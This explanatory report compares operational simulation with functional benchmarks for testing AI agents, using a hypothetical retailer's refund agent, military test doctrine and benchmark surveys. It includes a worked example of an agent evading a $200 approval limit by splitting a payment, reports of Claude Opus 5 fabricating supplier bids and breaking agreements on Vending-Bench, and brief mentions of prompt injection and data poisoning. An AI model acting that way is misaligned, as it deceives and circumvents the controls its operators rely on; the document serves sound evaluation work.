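# Operational Simulation and Security Testing of AI Systems in Realistic Deployment Conditions

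## What operational simulation is and where it comes from

Operational simulation tests an AI system by putting it to work in a copy of the organisation that will use it. The copy contains the organisation's rules, working versions of its tools, realistic data, a stream of events, and people or stand-ins for people. Testers observe what the system does over a period of ordinary work. Testers more commonly use a functional benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which measures whether an AI can do something and lets people compare systems.

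Military buyers have made a similar distinction for about seventy years. They test a new aircraft against its specification, then give it to an ordinary crew to see whether the crew can use it to do its job. People who test AI in realistic conditions have borrowed from that practice, though parts of it fit AI badly.

### The terms, and a refund agent

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, data access, filters and human supervision. The difference matters because one model can be used in many systems, and a system that can move money poses problems that a system that only drafts emails does not. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps, such as looking up an order, checking a delivery record and then issuing a payment.

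Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. The agent will receive 10,000 requests a month and can pay up to $200 on each, while larger requests go to staff. If every request were for $200 and the agent paid them all, the retailer would pay out $2 million in a month without any human approval.

The retailer would first want to know whether the agent can apply the refund policy. A functional benchmark measures this. Someone writes a few hundred cases with known right answers and counts how many the agent gets right. In one case, for example, a customer might return an unopened kettle after 20 days with a receipt.

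To test whether the agent can do the job for a month, the retailer needs an operational simulation. It copies its order database and connects the agent to a payment system that moves no real money. During the simulated month, the warehouse logs some returns three days late, the policy changes on the 12th, and forty requests above $200 pile up because a supervisor is on holiday. One customer writes in twice about the same order from two email addresses. Whether the agent pays that customer twice depends on the records and the tools as much as on the model. Testers call a starting situation with a goal a "scenario" and one complete attempt at it a "run".

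Some customers will try to cheat. In a security test, the tester acts as an adversary and tries to make the system break its rules, leak data or misuse its permissions, for example by sending photographs of somebody else's broken television or hiding an instruction to approve the claim in a delivery note. A fault that affects one request in a thousand produces about ten bad decisions a month among honest customers, but a cheat who discovers it will use it every time. Security tests can take place inside an operational simulation, though evaluators often treat them as a separate kind of work. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes adversarial probing. It also excludes tests of agents, because agents raise extra questions about reliability and the software around the model.

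A field trial tests the system with real users or in real operations, usually with limits on what it may do. The retailer might route 5% of its requests to the agent, cap payouts at $20 and have a clerk review each one. Customers then respond with their own money at stake, a condition that no simulation can fully reproduce. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), combined model testing, red teaming (its term for adversarial testing) and field testing in a pilot evaluation.

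Two further terms describe how good a test is. Fidelity is how closely a part of the simulation behaves like the real thing it stands for, and it can vary widely between parts. The copied payment system may respond exactly as the live one does, while the simulated customers are far more patient than real customers who have waited three weeks for a refund. Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts what happens in real use. If the AI system makes wrong decisions on 2% of requests in the simulation, the retailer expects about 200 wrong decisions a month. If 600 occur in the first live month, the test had poor predictive validity, even if the simulation seemed realistic. High fidelity is a reason to expect a good forecast, but only comparison with real use can show whether the forecast was good.

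### Developmental and operational testing

The military version of these ideas is older and more formal. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described it in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force. Developmental testing runs throughout a system's acquisition. It helps engineers with the design and verifies that the system meets its technical performance specifications and the terms of the contract. It covers components, subsystems, and the integration of hardware with software.

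Operational testing, as the National Academies define it, measures whether a system can carry out its mission when "representative personnel" use it in the surroundings where the force plans to use it. Conditions should be as close as possible to those of combat. The requirement for "representative personnel" is the demanding part. It rules out tests in which the engineers who built the system also operate it, since they know its quirks and work around them without noticing.

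A specification for the refund agent might require it to apply the policy correctly in 98% of written cases. The mission is broader, requiring that customers with valid claims get their money reasonably soon, that customers without them do not, and that the clerks can keep up with the cases the agent passes on. An agent could meet the specification and still fail the mission by escalating so many borderline requests that the clerks start approving them without reading them.

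In the traditional Air Force sequence, developmental testing ends before operational testing begins. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. The service can field a system after it passes both. The next formal milestone is initial operating capability, when an ordinary unit can use the system effectively. The last is full operational capability, which may come several years later for complex weapons.

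The committee found that this sequence had worked well for most Air Force weapons, but that the clean split between its phases was not designed with AI in mind and fails for AI systems. It reasoned that developers retrain models as conditions change, and that a model in service is certain to meet situations absent from its training data. The committee therefore wanted testing to continue throughout the system's life, with equipment that records the model's failures in operation and simulations in which developers can recreate them. In 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for doing so.

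The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its supplier replaces the model in March, a simulation run in February no longer describes the system in use. The distinction between meeting a specification and accomplishing a mission still holds, but testing no longer moves in only one direction from the first to the second.

### DoD Manual 5000.101

The Pentagon's rules for operational testing of AI are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since December 9, 2024. They also cover live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality under realistic attack. The glossary separates an AI model, which is a component, from an AI-enabled system, which is anything that operates wholly or partly by means of AI. (Its "functional testing" exercises an entire system, so the phrase does not mean the same as a functional benchmark.)

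That separation shapes the requirements for operational testers, who may examine the model alone but must examine it as integrated with the rest of the system, including its interaction with other components and with the people who work alongside it. Besides accuracy, they measure whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its expected range of performance. They also measure whether users notice odd behaviour and react in time, and how good their instructions are. A retailer following the same approach would test the clerks who receive the large refund requests together with the agent that sends them.

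The manual is just as particular about data, which should represent the conditions of actual operations. It distinguishes four datasets:

- Training data, from which developers train the model. Testers may not use it to evaluate operational performance.
- Validation data, drawn from the same population, with which developers check learning and adjust settings.
- Test data, which developers and testers share so that both evaluate the finished model consistently.
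- Independent test data, which has no item in common with the other three and which testers do not share with developers.

The independent set has to contain both new and familiar kinds of example and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It should also grow over time. A "trusted agent", meaning a custodian rather than software, helps to develop and maintain the test datasets, and the test organisations hold back data for their own use. They keep it secret because developers who have seen the questions can build a system that answers little else, sometimes without intending to. Similarly, the retailer's auditors could withhold from the supplier a batch of last winter's refund requests, including some with wrong order numbers. NIST began a civilian programme on the same principle in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the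 programme withholds test data from models before evaluation to give a more objective assessment than public benchmarks do.

The manual discusses simulation in terms of what the military calls live, virtual and constructive environments. As usually defined, live exercises have real people using real equipment, virtual ones have real people using simulators, and constructive ones simulate both the people and the equipment. Combining the three lets testers explore failures safely and test conditions too rare or dangerous to stage. But they must first check how faithfully the environment represents both the system and its surroundings. They must also define adequate testing, for instance by measuring how closely the test data match the operational environment.

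Live-fire tests must also include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, in which an attacker deceives the finished system. Once the system is in the field, the test organisations must detect drift in the incoming data and support a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

### The gap where generative AI should be

The manual does not apply to AI like the refund agent, although all of this would suit the agent rather well. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as an image classifier does. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The stated reason is that test procedures for these were not yet mature, and the Pentagon promised to update the manual when they were.

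It had not done so by July 2026. *DoW Issuances*, the official list kept by the Department of War (the Defense Department's name since late 2025), still showed the manual with its original date and no change number. Two days after the manual took effect, the Pentagon's AI office released a separate toolkit on the risks of generative AI, announced in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), released in February 2025, explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because outputs are unpredictable, small changes in input can matter a great deal, and the range of possible settings is enormous. It, too, leaves the testing of generative AI to future releases. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental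 Test and Evaluation* (2026), a new manual released in February 2026, deals with cyber testing.

The Pentagon began using commercial models before the procedures were in place. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon's internal portal offered three families of commercial models by the end of August 2026. A January 2026 memorandum calls for the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, according to Courtney (2026) in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper that treats the 2024 manual as current. Courtney also describes a countervailing law, which required that a team be set up by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, with performance standards and testing procedures.

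It is doubtful that anyone has the staff to do this. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, reports that the defence secretary cut the operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and that the office then dropped nearly 100 programmes from oversight without adapting its methods to general-purpose models. The commentary argues for more funding and should be read as advocacy, but government auditors found a similar shortage in a different office. The division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the auditors that the division had not convened its working council partly because it was working on guidance for generative AI.

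The missing procedures are a gap in policy more than in know-how. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025), a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, describes how an operational test of a language-model system could work. The test would measure how well the system and its user together complete tasks that require reasoning, and O'Brien leaves aside whether language models themselves reason. Testers vary the things likely to affect the result, such as the user's experience and deadline, the difficulty of the task and the state of the documents. They include requests to which the right answer is no, that rest on a false premise, or that the available documents cannot answer. A customer who confidently cites a 90-day return window when the policy allows 30 would make a good test of the refund agent.

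Civilian guidance has begun to move in the same direction. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, offers organisations a four-stage method for designing assessments around their own objectives. It covers language models and agents from the start.

### What benchmarks do well

O'Brien compares the use of benchmarks in industry and academia to developmental testing. The comparison is fair because both examine performance under conditions the tester sets in advance. O'Brien considers benchmarks useful for comparing models reproducibly, though an operational test can succeed without them.

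Benchmarks are cheap because nobody has to copy a company's databases or recruit its clerks. The tasks and scoring rule stay the same, so another team can repeat the measurement, and a difference between two scores is easier to attribute to the systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied draft guidance in January 2026, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every evaluation objective.

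A retailer choosing among five models can run them all through the same few hundred refund cases and drop any model that misapplies the policy when the facts are clean and complete. Building a simulated month for each model would make little sense. The retailer can also rerun the cases whenever the supplier changes something, and catch an obvious deterioration the same day. An operational simulation is worse for this kind of work because it reproduces one retailer's order system, approval rules and staff habits, so a competitor with different ones could learn little from the score.

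## What benchmarks leave out of work in organisations

Functional benchmarks are cheap to run, and their results are easy to compare, largely because they leave out the organisation. Each of the retailer's written refund cases comes complete with a receipt and a settled policy, so the agent never has to ask anyone for help. In the simulated month, the receipt may be missing, and the supervisor who could settle the matter is on holiday. The table compares typical tests of each kind, though many real tests fall between the two.

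| | Functional benchmark | Operational simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tested | Usually a model in a standard test setup | The whole AI system, with its own tools, permissions and supervision |
| Source of tasks | A fixed set, the same for every entrant | The organisation's own work, arriving as events |
| Other people | None, or one simulated user | Customers, colleagues and supervisors, real or simulated |
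| Authority and rules | Stated in the instructions | Spread over policies, approval limits and people who may be away |
| Duration | One task at a time | Days or weeks of work, in which early mistakes cause later ones |
| Consequences | A lost point | Altered records, spent budgets and extra work for others, all inside the copy |
| Scoring | Correct answers or completed tasks, usually as one number | Results, broken rules, delays and costs, reported separately |

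### Organisational task difficulty

Several of these rows concern what *Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) calls organisational task difficulty. It arises when the worker has to find the objective, the inputs and the authority to act, reconcile them, or get them from somebody else. Technical task difficulty is how hard the work is for someone who already has all three.

One example is a human resources employee who, after a merger, must work out the dates from which to count the service of a group of colleagues. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, some of the information may be confidential, and a deadline affects whom to approach first.

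Technical difficulty and organisational difficulty vary independently. An engineering problem with a complete specification can be very hard technically and easy organisationally. A $250 refund for a broken lamp is technically easy but organisationally hard when the agent is not allowed to pay it, the clerk who is allowed to pay it wants a photograph, and the customer has already sent one to a different address.

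Barres and colleagues draw on organisation theory to divide the conditions around a task into six dimensions. The examples here come from the refund desk:

- Task interdependence is how far the work depends on other people's activities. The agent cannot close a return until the warehouse has logged it.
- Information structure is where the necessary knowledge sits, and whether the sources agree. Perhaps only one clerk knows that a certain courier marks parcels as delivered a day early.
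- Authority structure is who may request, decide, approve or override. Formal authority comes from a position or contract. Real authority is effective control, which may lie with a senior clerk whose advice the supervisor always follows.
- Temporal structure covers waiting, deadlines, interruptions and the order in which things must happen.
- Incentive structure is whether the people involved want the same outcome, and what they stand to gain or lose. A customer wants the money, while the fraud team wants fewer payouts.
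- Environmental dynamism is whether conditions change while the work is under way, as when the refund policy changes on the 12th.

Work becomes harder in this sense when people's tasks depend on each other, not simply when more people are involved. Twenty clerks handling unrelated requests need little coordination. Success also depends on how the agent does the work. An agent that reaches the right decision but skips an approval or reveals a customer's address has done the job badly.

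Barres and colleagues examined how much of this is covered by 522 prominent benchmarks. These came from two industry indices, from papers that leading research conferences had singled out, and from the documents of five AI labs, counting only benchmarks that at least two of the labs reported. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each benchmark's paper or web page and recorded three levels of evidence for every dimension. Designers "mention" a dimension if they discuss it anywhere, even as a limitation. They "claim" it if they describe it as part of the tasks, the environment or the grading. They "measure" it if they report a separate result for it.

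Designers mentioned at least one dimension in 60% of the benchmarks, claimed at least one in 23% (118 of 522) and measured at least one in 16%. In about half of the 118, they claimed only one. Information structure was the most common dimension, with 66 benchmarks, and task interdependence was the least common, with 19.

Those counts overstate how much organisational structure the benchmarks contain. All 27 benchmarks with an authority structure relied on formal authority, which in 11 of them amounted to a written policy the agent had to follow. Colleagues held some of the necessary knowledge in only four of the 66 benchmarks with an information structure. Only two of the 19 benchmarks with task interdependence placed the agent among colleagues in an organisation. One of the two was TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software firm.

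Separate measurement matters because a single success rate does not show why an agent failed. If the refund agent pays $250 without approval and fails the case, the retailer cannot tell from the total whether the agent misread the policy or ignored the approval limit. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, separates such causes by comparing an agent acting alone with the same agent guiding a simulated user through the same kind of task. When the agent had to guide a user, success dropped by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini. Those models are old, so the sizes of the drops are of historical interest, but anyone can repeat the comparison with a current model.

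The survey has weaknesses. A second pass over 40 benchmarks agreed with the first on 94% of the claims, which shows that the language model was consistent, but it may still have been wrong. It also read descriptions rather than the tasks themselves, so it would miss an approval step that the designers built but didn't describe. Two of the researchers work at Mercor, which builds AI benchmarks, and Victor Barres led the work on τ²-bench. The 23% is therefore a rough figure, but even if the true share were twice as high, most prominent benchmarks would still contain none of the six dimensions.

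### Real projects without the organisation

The Remote Labor Index falls between the two columns of the table. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had met that standard on 41.3% of the projects.

The index draws its tasks from paid work, which makes it far closer to the economy than an examination is, but it leaves out the organisation around that work. Barres and colleagues found none of their six dimensions in the index, because the agent works alone and has the relevant materials from the start. They regard the work as organisationally simple rather than unrealistic. The omission may matter least for freelance projects, since a client who hires a stranger has to write down most of the brief, although clients still change their minds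 and freelancers still ask questions.

The 41.3% figure does not measure how much of a clerk's job at the retailer the model could do. That share could be much higher, because most refund decisions are technically easier than a professional design project. It could also be lower, because the clerk spends most of the day dealing with late warehouse records and customers who leave things out.

### The model and the system around it

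A benchmark can also leave out much of the system that the organisation will use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as B = f(M, S, C), where B is the behaviour of the deployed system and M is the model. S is what developers build around the model, including its instructions, memory, tools and interface. C is the context, meaning the users, the task and the arrangements for oversight. Someone who knows only M cannot work out B, unless S and C stay fixed or make no difference.

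For example, two medical systems can share one model but respond differently to a question about a drug interaction. The first answers at once, while the second must establish the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, although a doctor using the systems would notice it on the first day.

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four levels of evidence: the trained model itself, its responses to fixed inputs, its part in an extended interaction, and the deployed system inside a workflow with rules and supervision. In their view, a claim about one level needs evidence from that level. Most alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as people intend, provide evidence about responses to fixed inputs.

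They tested that description on 16 benchmarks. Two trained coders from outside the research team scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight properties, where 0 meant absent, 1 partial or incidental, and 2 explicitly measured. The properties were:

- handling of unclear requests
- the user's control over how the model reaches an answer
- help for the user in checking the answer
- memory of earlier turns
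- building of shared understanding
- who does the work of correcting misunderstandings
- adaptation to the individual user
- realism of workflow and oversight

Agreement between the coders was high, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

All 16 benchmarks scored 0 on helping the user check an answer. Fifteen scored 0 on user control, and τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, scored 1. It was also the only one to score 2 on workflow realism. The first gap is serious for the refund desk because a clerk who receives an escalated claim needs to see which delivery record the agent relied on, and showing it would not raise the agent's score on any of these benchmarks.

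Benchmarks built from real data still leave out parts of work in organisations. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public hold conversations with models and vote on the answers. Arena-Hard uses prompts from the same conversations but scores single responses. Chatbot Arena received 4 of the 16 available points and Arena-Hard received 1. A retailer that turned last year's refund emails into one-shot questions would also lose the back-and-forth.

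The sample is small, and the researchers chose it for its relevance to their argument. They also concede that a different research tradition would have produced a different list of properties. The audit is evidence of how far current benchmarks fall short, but their conclusion about what the formula permits does not depend on it.

They then ran an experiment on the S in the formula. They gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of instructions, which produced 180 transcripts. The plainest set only asked for an answer. Another told the model to ask about anything unclear, another to propose a plan and wait for confirmation, and the last to state its assumptions and uncertainty and suggest ways to check the answer. Coders who did not know which instructions the model had received scored its help with checking from 0 to 2. The last set raised Claude Opus 4.7's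 score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets, and Llama 4 Scout scored highest with the plainest set.

Each of those averages is based on about a dozen transcripts, and the instructions explicitly called for the behaviour that the coders then scored. The experiment cannot show whether users would catch more errors, but it suggests that a replacement model may not follow an instruction that the old one followed.

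The effect of the test setup can be much larger than that. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups the organisation uses to run it. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The adapted setup uses the provider's memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

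The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's November 2026 results for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, for $24,200, and 100% on the adapted one, for $4,100. For the original GPT-6 Astra, the gap between the two setups depended on how much reasoning the testers allowed. At the highest setting it scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% on the adapted one, and at the low setting it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

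OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* had earlier objected that the standard setup discarded a model's reasoning and cut off older parts of the history, whereas ChatGPT and Codex keep the reasoning and summarise long conversations. This is a fair point about how people use OpenAI's products, but it does not make the standard score wrong, because fair comparison between companies requires a common interface. ARC Prize reports the standard and adapted scores separately, as measures of different things. Publicity is less careful about this distinction. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI declared the arrival of artificial general intelligence on the basis of GPT-6 Astra's best adapted score, 99.9%. A buyer needs to know which setup, if either, resembles the software that will run on its own premises.

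A similar dispute arose over a test of chatbots before the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that researchers conducting the test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots real questions from voters. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, as were about one in three of Claude's. Anthropic responded that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some key safeguards may have been inactive. The testers said they had compared Claude's answers through that interface with its answers on the web and found them similar.

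NPR does not say which safeguards Anthropic meant, and it gives no figures from the testers' internal comparison. One candidate is the election banner that *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) lists among Anthropic's measures, which directs Claude's users to TurboVote, a voting information service. If the banner is the safeguard, both sides could be right, because the text of the answer might be equally wrong on both interfaces while the web user also sees a link to the correct deadline. Whether the banner prevents a missed registration then depends on how many people follow the link, which cannot be determined by grading the answers. The testers were still right to compare the interfaces, and their comparison counts against any simple claim that the developer interface explains Claude's errors. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024) attached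 the same caveat to an earlier test of five models through developer interfaces.

An answer sometimes comes from a different model than the one the user selected. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), but Fable has stricter safeguards. When these block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answers instead. A biology company that chose Fable because of the shared model's benchmark scores could therefore receive much of its work from the older model.

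### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Benchmark designers know how to include features such as an absent supervisor or a contradictory record, and many are already adding them. Designers claimed an organisational dimension for one of the 49 prominent benchmarks that Barres and colleagues dated before 2023, and for 42 of the 129 (33%) from January to October 2026, although part of the rise reflects what the indices track. Barres and colleagues also examined 523 conference papers on benchmarks with an organisational setting or a game, and 77% of the papers claimed at least one organisational dimension.

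Benchmarks can also grade conduct. thezvi quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis on an alignment score of 37.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 9.3% for the previous best model, largely because the model asked permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks and did not leak personal data. A designer could combine such tasks with a published test setup and replace the tasks often enough that developers could not train on the answers. Everyone could then use the results, including small firms that may never afford a simulation.

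In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) accept much of this. They call recent dynamic benchmarks genuine progress and regard a good score as necessary evidence for a consequential deployment, but they argue that two failures remain however difficult benchmarks become.

They call one "proxy displacement", in which evaluators measure something convenient in place of what they care about. One of their cases is a healthcare algorithm that used patients' cost to insurers as a stand-in for medical need, and so enrolled too few Black patients. A harder test of cost prediction would have left that mistake untouched. The other failure, "temporal collapse", is treating performance at one moment as a lasting ability. Students may complete more exercises with an AI's help and remember less a month later, and a static benchmark contains no later month in which to find out. (A further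 failure on their list, averages that hide harm to particular groups, seems easier to repair, since designers can report results for each group.)

Their evidence is 28 deployment cases, including a hospital system for predicting sepsis that missed 67% of sepsis cases after strong internal validation. The researchers collected cases of disappointment, so the collection cannot show how often a good score precedes a bad deployment. Several of the systems, including the sepsis predictor, are not generative AI. The reply is still persuasive about what a score can contain, since that point does not depend on how often deployments fail.

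GPT-6.2 Astra completed ARC-AGI-3, a new and difficult benchmark made up of games. But thezvi quotes Every, a 30-person company that tried the model on its own work and reported that nobody on the team loved it, partly because it stopped too soon on coding projects. One company's impressions are weak evidence, and other users praised the model, but Every could not have predicted these complaints from the benchmark result.

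The reply supports operational simulation less than it may appear to. If the retailer scores its simulated month by how fast the agent closes requests, it repeats the mistake of relying on a proxy, in a more expensive test. Simulated clerks also can't show whether real clerks will stop checking the agent's work after six months. Mondal and Bhardwaj want evaluators to track people's abilities over time, and would allow simulated users only after checking them against data from real deployments.

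Better benchmarks could close the gaps that designers can specify. A fixed set of cases can include approval limits, conflicting documents, deadlines and mid-task policy changes, along with a score for whether a clerk could check the agent's reasoning. Thousands of companies face these problems, so it would be wasteful for each to rediscover them in a private simulation. Designers can also narrow the gap between model and system by publishing results from more than one setup, as ARC Prize does, or by testing products through the interface that customers use.

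Benchmarks cannot test a configuration that exists in only one company, such as the retailer's payment tool and its clerks' queue, without becoming operational simulations. Knowledge that people have but cannot put into words is even harder to include. Barres and colleagues found it in two of the 522 prominent benchmarks, and found real authority, as distinct from formal authority, in none. The retailer can include both in a simulation only if its own clerks take part, and it will learn how the agent changes their habits only by watching them work with it for months.

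## Building a simulated organisation

To test the refund agent with the retailer's own tools, clerks and holiday rota, someone has to build a copy of them. Much of the work is deciding what to copy and how to score what happens in the simulation. Several research groups have built simulated companies since 2024, and their choices are a useful guide. However, most of these companies are benchmarks, and a score on one may not settle a particular employer's decision.

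### From a decision to a working copy

The builder starts with the decision the test must inform. Suppose the retailer has to decide whether the agent may pay claims of up to $200 without approval from the start, or only up to $50. The simulated month then needs many claims between $50 and $200, and the clerks who would handle them under the lower limit, but it can leave out the marketing department. The retailer should also write down before the test which results would make it choose $50, such as more than 1% of payments going to customers without a valid claim. Otherwise, a manager who has already announced the launch is likely to find reasons to accept almost any result.

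Next, the builder maps the workflow by following real claims from the first email to the payment, noting who handled each one, which records they opened and where it waited. The written procedure is only a starting point. If clerks settle doubtful returns by phoning the warehouse, and the procedure doesn't mention those calls, a simulation based only on the procedure will make those returns harder for the agent than they are for the clerks.

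The builder then copies the databases, tools, permissions and written rules. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run computer networks and IT services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) say that such an environment needs data to observe, tools to call, policies and approvals, a defined set of permitted actions, and measures of success. They argue that without the tools and policies, testers can judge only the quality of the agent's story. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), the simulated software firm TheAgentCompany has its own working servers for project management, code, chat and files, already filled with data, and language models play the employees.

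Real company records contain customers' names and addresses, so *Era by Eon* (2026) uses code to generate an entire fictional company, including call transcripts, from a specification and a seed, a number that fixes every random choice. The same seed always produces the same company. Changing it from 42 to 43 produced another firm with 250 customers and 2,500 deals, but most of the names were different, as were the contracts and support tickets. The builders can therefore issue a new company if developers may have trained on the old one. Before the agent sees a question, the software recomputes the answer from what the simulated tools return and drops the question if any check fails. This guards against tasks that no agent could complete with the information available.

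Generated records contain only the irregularities that somebody thought to program. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), professionals acted out whole projects, with one as the customer and the others as partners, analysts and associates. They sent each other emails, did research, and revised their spreadsheets and slides. The 33 resulting workplaces cover investment banking, management consulting and law, and their files probably contain clutter that nobody would design. Every new workplace requires experts' time. The retailer could combine the two approaches by generating thousands of routine claims with code and having a few clerks act out the fifty most awkward ones.

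The copy is static until the builder adds a clock. Then an unanswered approval request gets older, and a bad decision on the 3rd produces a complaint on the 15th. The builder also has to hide some facts from the agent, such as whether the customer really posted the parcel.

The builder also inserts faults, because real ones are too rare to wait for. Bilal and colleagues give a worked example that is easy to adapt to refunds. Testers replay 100 cases, 50 with enough evidence for a decision and 50 with a necessary record removed. If the agent stops or escalates in 42 of the incomplete cases and 6 of the complete ones, its stopping score is 42/50 − 6/50 = 0.72. They want testers to report both rates as well, because the score alone could hide that an agent stops too often when it has enough evidence or too rarely when it doesn't.

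### State, observation, action and event

A short piece of notation makes the design easier to check. At each step t, the simulated company has a state s(t), which includes everything true of it, recorded or not. The agent receives an observation o(t), which is the part of the state that its tools reveal, and takes an action a(t). Meanwhile, the outside world may produce an event e(t). A transition rule T turns these into the next state:

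s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t), e(t))

For the refund agent, the state includes the orders, payments, returned goods in the warehouse, current policy, clerks' queue and date. The agent's actions are to look up a record, write to a customer, or pay, refuse or escalate a claim. Events include a new claim, a late warehouse entry, the policy change on the 12th and the supervisor's holiday. Hidden information is anything in the state s(t) that is missing from the agent's observation o(t).

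*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the textbook version of this picture, the partially observable Markov decision process. In that version, the current state and action fix the probability of each possible next state. Writing the events separately moves that element of chance into e(t). Once the builder has fixed the month's events, T gives the same next state whenever the agent takes the same action in the same state. The retailer can then run the same month three times, with a $50 limit, with a $200 limit and with no agent. Any difference in wrong payments comes from the arrangement or from the agent's own variation between runs. The method is less exact when the customers are language models, because their replies depend on what the agent writes.

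### The right refund by a forbidden route

In the run below, a customer returns a $260 coffee machine and is entitled to a full refund. Refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval.

| Day | What the agent sees, o(t) | What it does, a(t) | Outside event, e(t) | What is true afterwards, s(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A claim for $260 and no return on record | Asks the customer to wait | The courier delivers the machine to the warehouse | The machine is on a shelf, but not in the records |
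| 13 | Still no return on record | Waits | The warehouse logs the machine | The records show that a refund is due |
| 14 | A valid return above its limit | Asks the supervisor for approval | The supervisor is on holiday | The request sits in the queue |
| 16 | A complaint from the customer and no approval | Pays $200, then $60 | None | The customer has $260, and the request is still open |

The customer has received the right amount, so this run passes if the scoring program only compares the payment with the correct answer, just as it would if the agent had found a deputy to approve the claim. But the agent knew about the limit and paid the claim in a way that avoided it, and it could do the same with a claim for $2,000.

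The run also exposes a fault in the payment tool, which enforces the limit on each payment, not each claim. The tester learns this only if the copied tool has the same gap as the live one. If the builder had corrected the copy to enforce the limit on each claim, it would have blocked the second payment, and the retailer would have launched with the gap in place. The simulation therefore needs to copy permissions more accurately than, say, the wording of customers' emails.

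Testers could catch this case by checking the final state for an approval as well as a payment. Other violations don't change the final state. If the agent had opened a neighbour's order history to guess whether the customer was honest, every balance and approval would still look normal. Testers therefore also need a log of the agent's actions and a way to score them.

Bilal and colleagues propose scoring an agent's path by adding up the information gained at each step, minus the step's cost and a penalty if it breaks a policy. With this method, a high score can hide a violation. If each useful lookup earns 1 point and a violation loses 2, a run with six useful lookups and one violation scores 4 before step costs, while a run with three lookups and no violations scores 3. They therefore want testers to report violations separately, counting attempted and completed violations apart, so that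 good work can't offset them. Partial credit needs the same care. TheAgentCompany awards it at checkpoints within each task, which shows how far an agent got, but an agent that completes four of five checkpoints may have missed the approval.

Vending-Bench shows what can happen when the main score covers only the final state. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and faces dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record mean balance of $11,182 in a version where models compete with each other. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should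 have led to refunds.

The instructions were to make more money than the other models, so the behaviour may reflect the goal as much as the model. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), by Andon Labs, the company behind the test, had already reported deceptive behaviour in several earlier Claude models, an improvement in Opus 4.8 and a regression in Fable 5. A bank balance shows none of this, so a retailer that scored its refund agent by money saved would have ranked the worst-behaved run first.

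### The ladder of realism

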